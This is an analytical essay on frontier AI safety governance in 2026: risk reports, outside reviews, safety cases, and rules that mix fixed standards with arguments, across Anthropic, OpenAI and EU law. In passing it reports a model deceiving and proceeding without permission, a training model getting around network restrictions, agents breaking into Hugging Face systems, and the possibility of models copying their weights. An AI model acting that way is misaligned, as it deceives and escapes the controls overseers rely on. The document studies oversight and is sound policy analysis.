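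In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. In the misuse case, Clymer and colleagues support the claim that safeguards will stay in place partly by saying that no outsider seems likely to remove them. Anthropic's gap shows that a developer can also lose a safeguard by accident, so this claim needs evidence from regular checks.

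### Whether a review changed a decision

None of these reviews visibly changed a decision about a model. Their clearest effect was on the documents. Anthropic revised the sabotage report during METR's review, and METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey.

This is partly because of timing. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sends a Risk Report to any outside reviewers after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants reviewers to finish before the board and the trust look at the report, but doesn't yet require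 this.

Reviews could still have an effect that outsiders don't see. METR sent Anthropic its objections weeks before publishing them, and a company that expects criticism may drop a weak claim or test a model more thoroughly. But there is no known case of Anthropic delaying or restricting a model because a reviewer rejected its argument.

Test results and an incident have both changed OpenAI's decisions. In September 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI could compare the two models directly, so it had a clear result before release. After a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training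 and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for what a developer should establish before a frontier training run. It wrote that the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. They do not cover internal use or public release.

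Arguing for safety before training is harder in one way, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can't show that the model will be honest, so it has to rely more on evidence that a dishonest one could not escape. This evidence can be fairly strong because engineers can test containment in advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to IT之家, OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A reviewer could check that by giving the order and timing the result.

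The September guidelines also call for written dissents, in which staff explain how a run might go wrong, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi thinks the plan would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but would still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a list of known dangers leaves out the unknown ones. The same objection applies to the misuse case, because it depends on experts having found the only serious route to harm.

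By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so OpenAI still judges its own arguments.

### Who judges

At Anthropic, staff with relevant expertise draft the Risk Report, collect internal criticism, and usually ask some outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. The trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August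 report when thezvi discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic also gives the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees. They know the systems well and can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, which makes it harder for Anthropic to publish a claim that many of them know to be false. But they work for the company making the argument, and none of them can stop a release.

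Both companies say that outsiders should eventually do the judging. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. OpenAI has urged Congress to require independent assessments, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The two companies and Google also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It could give reviewers a common standard of proof, but any companies that funded or ran it would have an interest in keeping that standard easy to meet.

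Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor with a legal duty should be harder to ignore than a reviewer the company has invited. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about three months, so an annual audit could come after several models have already been released. The audits' value will also depend on whether auditors judge the developer's reasoning or only check that it followed its own procedures.

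In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. This could solve the timing problem, because an embedded evaluator can see test results as they arrive and object before release. But evaluators who share an office with the developers and need their cooperation every day may come to share their assumptions. They would be much more useful if they could publish a disagreement without the company's permission.

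METR did not have that freedom in its review of the February report. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, although it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the redaction of sensitive details. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a similar power over METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which they let METR test internal models. They could approve which of their non-public evidence the report included, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary by the aggregator Backlist.

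Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since a full account of how classifiers fail would help attackers. But secrecy leaves the public relying on a few reviewers, and there are not many to choose from. Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this kind of work. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, but it says it lacks the relevant expertise in weapons and cybersecurity, and it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

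Confirmation bias is harder to guard against than secrecy. The people who write a developer's argument usually expect its model to be safe, just as everyone involved with the Nimrod's safety case expected the aircraft to be safe, and they choose which evidence to collect. A survey at Anthropic shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Anthropic's staff questioned the answers that suggested danger, which is reasonable in itself, but they do not seem to have questioned the reassuring ones equally. It would have been better to follow up on all 16.

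Even so, METR could find these faults because Anthropic wrote down its argument instead of just announcing that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Anyone could see some of the faults, such as the gap between fully automating research and greatly speeding it up, but not all of them. METR learned only from private correspondence with Anthropic that one employee had never answered the main question.

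## Rules that combine fixed standards with arguments

Most frontier AI rules rely partly on a fixed list, which depends on its writers' foresight, and partly on open arguments, which depend on whoever judges them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (in its Frontier Safety Framework) all set some fixed requirements and rely on arguments for others. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice that lets them set their own risk tiers, and the AI Act lets them depart from official standards if they can show that another method works.

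| How the rule combines them | Example | Fixed in advance | Left to argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different treatment for different risks | Anthropic's version 2.2, DeepMind's framework | Security against theft | Misaligned goals (Anthropic), safe deployment (DeepMind) |
| A floor with an argument on top | Anthropic's version 3.4 | ASL-3 protections as a minimum | Whether the remaining risk is small enough |
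| A threshold, then a test of sufficiency | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability levels and some safeguards | Whether the safeguards are enough |
| Required subjects, with the content left open | EU Code of Practice | What a developer must define and justify | The tiers and the level of acceptable risk |
| A standard or a proven equivalent | EU AI Act | One accepted way to comply | Any other way |

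### Security by list, misalignment by argument

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used fixed standards and arguments differently for each danger. A model above the CBRN-3 threshold had to meet the fixed ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. A model above AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, had to meet only the security standard, but Anthropic also had to write an affirmative case. This had to cover, where relevant, the model's capabilities, its alignment, the safeguards in place (such as monitoring), and why these together made the risk acceptable. For cyberattacks, Anthropic set no threshold or fixed safeguards, but promised to consult experts and keep testing.

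Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. The September 2025 version of its framework recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each capability threshold. The level is roughly SL2 for significant help with chemical or biological weapons and roughly SL4 for full automation of AI research. The framework has no such scale for deployment. Instead, staff write a safety case for a model that has reached a threshold, and a governance body inside the company decides whether the case is adequate.

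Treating theft this way makes sense because thieves attack computers, which a company can protect before it knows what its next model will be able to do. Engineers also know how to secure computers well, and the work has to start early.

Nobody can write a comparable list for misaligned goals, because the right protection depends on the model's goals, how well it can hide them and what it has access to. A developer can decide the access in advance but has to study the finished model to learn the other two.

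The division has a weakness at AI R&D-4, where Anthropic was worried mainly about sabotage rather than theft. The fixed half of the requirement protected mainly against theft, so confidence that a model was safe depended mostly on the affirmative case.

A model can also break into systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A model that can do this might copy its own weights or weaken the controls around them. Under a security standard designed to stop human thieves, it may have the same access as a trusted employee.

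AI is also changing what human thieves can do. The ASL-3 security standard excluded about ten non-state groups able to build new attacks from unknown software flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If ordinary criminals get similar tools, many more groups will have the skills that justified excluding those ten. Defenders can use the same tools to fix flaws first, but a security list from 2024 still needs regular revision.

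Even security specialists can't always tell what a list could reasonably require. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. It had not concentrated on comparable physical protection.

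Requiring an argument only above a threshold also brings back the problem of classifying models. Anthropic reduced this problem when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 by promising to report on the sabotage risk of every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore had to make much of the argument for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that model to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold, so a mistake in that judgment would have mattered less.

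### A floor with an argument on top

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a table that matches capability thresholds with what the company plans to do and what it recommends to the whole industry. The first row covers known chemical and biological weapons, and its threshold is close to the old CBRN-3.

In the company's column, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. The details may change as long as the protections stay at least as robust, and the classifiers in particular must be no weaker than its first ones.

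Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using their products or stealing their model weights. It thinks this will probably require safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably for long, and precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic promises to keep these protections in place for its own models and expects the models to meet the standard continuously, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because attackers keep adapting.

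Anthropic commits to stronger protection against theft than it suggests for the industry. Its ASL-3 security standard aims to stop most attackers, while the old ASL-2 standard aimed to stop opportunistic ones. At the next threshold, for new weapons, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. It promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, but thinks the industry would probably need security close to RAND's SL4.

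The calculation that compared the ladder with the argument regime can show how much a floor helps. Suppose every model the rule covers must have the fixed protections as well as an argument. A model that goes ahead on a bad argument then has a 0.2% risk (r1) instead of 2% (r0):

Risk with a floor = P × [t × r0 + (1 − t) × (a × r1 + (1 − a) × r2)]

With the same invented values, the risk is 0.043%, about a quarter of the argument regime's 0.177%. The benefit is smaller if the floor and the argument fail together. If every model with the wrong list also had a bad argument, the risk would be 0.064%.

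But if the floor and the argument apply only to models that testers place above the threshold, the risk is 0.178%, only slightly below the plain ladder's 0.195%, because dangerous models that testers place too low get neither. Most of the benefit comes from applying the floor to all models, though this means harmless models must meet it too. Anthropic is already close to doing this in biology.

A floor can also become less protective without anyone lowering it. Anthropic measures its classifiers against its first ones, but attackers now have better tools. An automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built in 2026 matched or beat the best human bounty entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Classifiers as robust as those of 2025 would give less protection against someone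 with a system like that. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot "assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Someone also has to check that the minimum safeguards are in place, since Anthropic missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. The policy makes the company mainly responsible for this check and for judging whether new protections are as robust as the old ones.

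### A threshold, then a test of sufficiency

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets fixed High and Critical thresholds and lists safeguards for them, but it doesn't fix how much those safeguards must reduce risk. They must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

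Two Critical models show why OpenAI might want this freedom. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly and limited what most users could do with it in cybersecurity, so its protection depends heavily on what the model refuses to do. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit flaws, and refusing such requests would have defeated the model's purpose. CNA reports that OpenAI instead gave it to a small group of vetted customers, which makes its protection depend heavily on who can use it. A single fixed list of deployment safeguards for Critical models would have been a bad fit for one of these products.

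The sufficiency test helps when the list omits a needed protection, because OpenAI can add it. The test does not help with a model that testers place below the threshold, and it leaves OpenAI to decide what "sufficient" means.

OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026, it was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It kept the High and Critical ratings and was still using them for GPT-6 Cyber in November. The larger changes are in what it does at each stage. During training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the finished product matter more. At every stage, staff must judge whether the protections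 together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

OpenAI also concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone, and now monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. The monitoring applies whether or not a model meets the contested threshold of long-range autonomy, so part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex matters less. California can enforce this monitoring as a commitment only if OpenAI writes it into the framework it publishes under SB 53.

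Outside organisations have begun to examine the part of the rules that depends on arguments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

OpenAI has also asked for international standards that would define good evidence and set baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards would make its sufficiency test much less vague, but they would not settle how much risk is acceptable unless someone also set a limit.

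The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves more to the developer but requires more explanation. Developers that sign its safety chapter must set a security goal specifying which attackers their protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, whereas Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. Developers also define their own risk tiers, normally based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must justify how they use the tiers to decide that a risk is acceptable, and give their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The regulator therefore sees both the tiers and the reasons for them. But a developer can still set a tier too high, and the office could not easily show this because the Code has no common tier for comparison.

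### A standard or a proven equivalent

A rule can also name one accepted way to comply and let a developer use another if it proves that the alternative is adequate. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. A developer that follows neither such a standard nor an approved code must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it would have to do this for its largest models until there was a standard it could follow. The Code similarly lets a developer replace many of its listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives.

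Suppose a standard requires developers to limit outgoing data so that copying a model's weights takes at least ten days, which gives staff time to notice a theft. For two terabytes of weights, a limit of 10 megabits a second meets the standard, because copying them would take about 18 days. One developer asks to skip the limit because it keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection.

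The developer's engineers can show that nothing leaves the isolated network over the internet. But when the reviewer asks how they move files on and off it, they say they use disks that two employees sign for. One disk can hold all the weights, and someone could carry it out of the building in an afternoon. The isolated network is therefore not equivalent to the standard's limit until the developer also controls the disks. The reviewer could find this fault because the standard gave the reason for the limit. If it had only required a limit of 10 megabits a second, nobody could have judged whether an isolated network was as good.

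This arrangement corrects a list that is wrong for a particular developer, but it also lets a bad argument replace a good list. In the earlier calculation, the list failed completely for 5% of the models that needed it, which left an average risk of about 0.2% for models that testers had placed correctly. Now suppose that a quarter of the alternatives that reviewers accept are worthless and the rest work as well as a suitable list:

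| Who uses an alternative | Risk for correctly placed models |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20% |
| Only developers for whom the list would fail | 0.12% |
| A fifth of all developers, whether or not the list would work for them | 0.27% |

In the last case, developers might apply because the alternative is cheaper. The option would then reduce risk only if fewer than 5% of accepted alternatives were worthless, since 5% is the list's failure rate.

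Reviewers may make fewer errors here than with an open-ended risk argument, because they can compare the proposed alternative with a definite standard. They can also refuse more easily, since rejecting an alternative only means that the developer has to follow the standard, while rejecting a whole safety case may block a product worth billions of dollars. If the reviewer is unsure, the standard applies. These advantages don't help when testers have placed a model in too low a tier, because the developer then needs neither the higher tier's standard nor an equivalent.

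### Anthropic's regulatory ladder

When Anthropic replaced its fixed levels in February 2026, it promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" for governments. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic described the ladder as requirements that scale with risk, with transparency and basic oversight for models of that time, stricter outside testing for more capable ones, and possibly something closer to the regulation of nuclear energy or finance for the most advanced. In July, Anthropic counted this goal as met by the Advanced AI Framework it had published in June.

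Anthropic (2026) recommends a single trigger rather than a series of levels like those in the ASL standards. The proposal would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover some rich laboratories that New York's revenue test misses because they have no product.

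All covered developers would have the same basic duties. They would publish and follow a safety framework, test for four kinds of risk, issue a risk report at least every six months, regularly engage an independent evaluator and maintain security against insiders. One of the four risks is offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic's own table in version 3.4 has no row for it.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* presents Anthropic's proposal as a roadmap from transparency and independent evaluation to government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The steps are mostly powers that a government could add over time. The proposal sets no capability levels with their own safeguards, and it does not name an AI capability that should prompt a government to add these powers. Anthropic may have left this out because its own capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

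The proposal fixes the procedure and leaves the risk argument open. In one option, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases in four situations:

- the developer has not published a required report or obtained a required review;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

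This is stronger than the laws in California and New York, because a bad finding about the model itself could stop a release. But Anthropic also suggests limiting the agency to these grounds, so that it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect developers from an arbitrary regulator. It would also prevent the agency from acting when it noticed a mistake that both the developer and a properly qualified evaluator had made.

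The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for the most lenient one, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Timing would remain a problem because the evaluator's published review would cover the latest risk report, and a developer could release a new model between reports. In October, Anthropic gave itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, who might see a model sooner.
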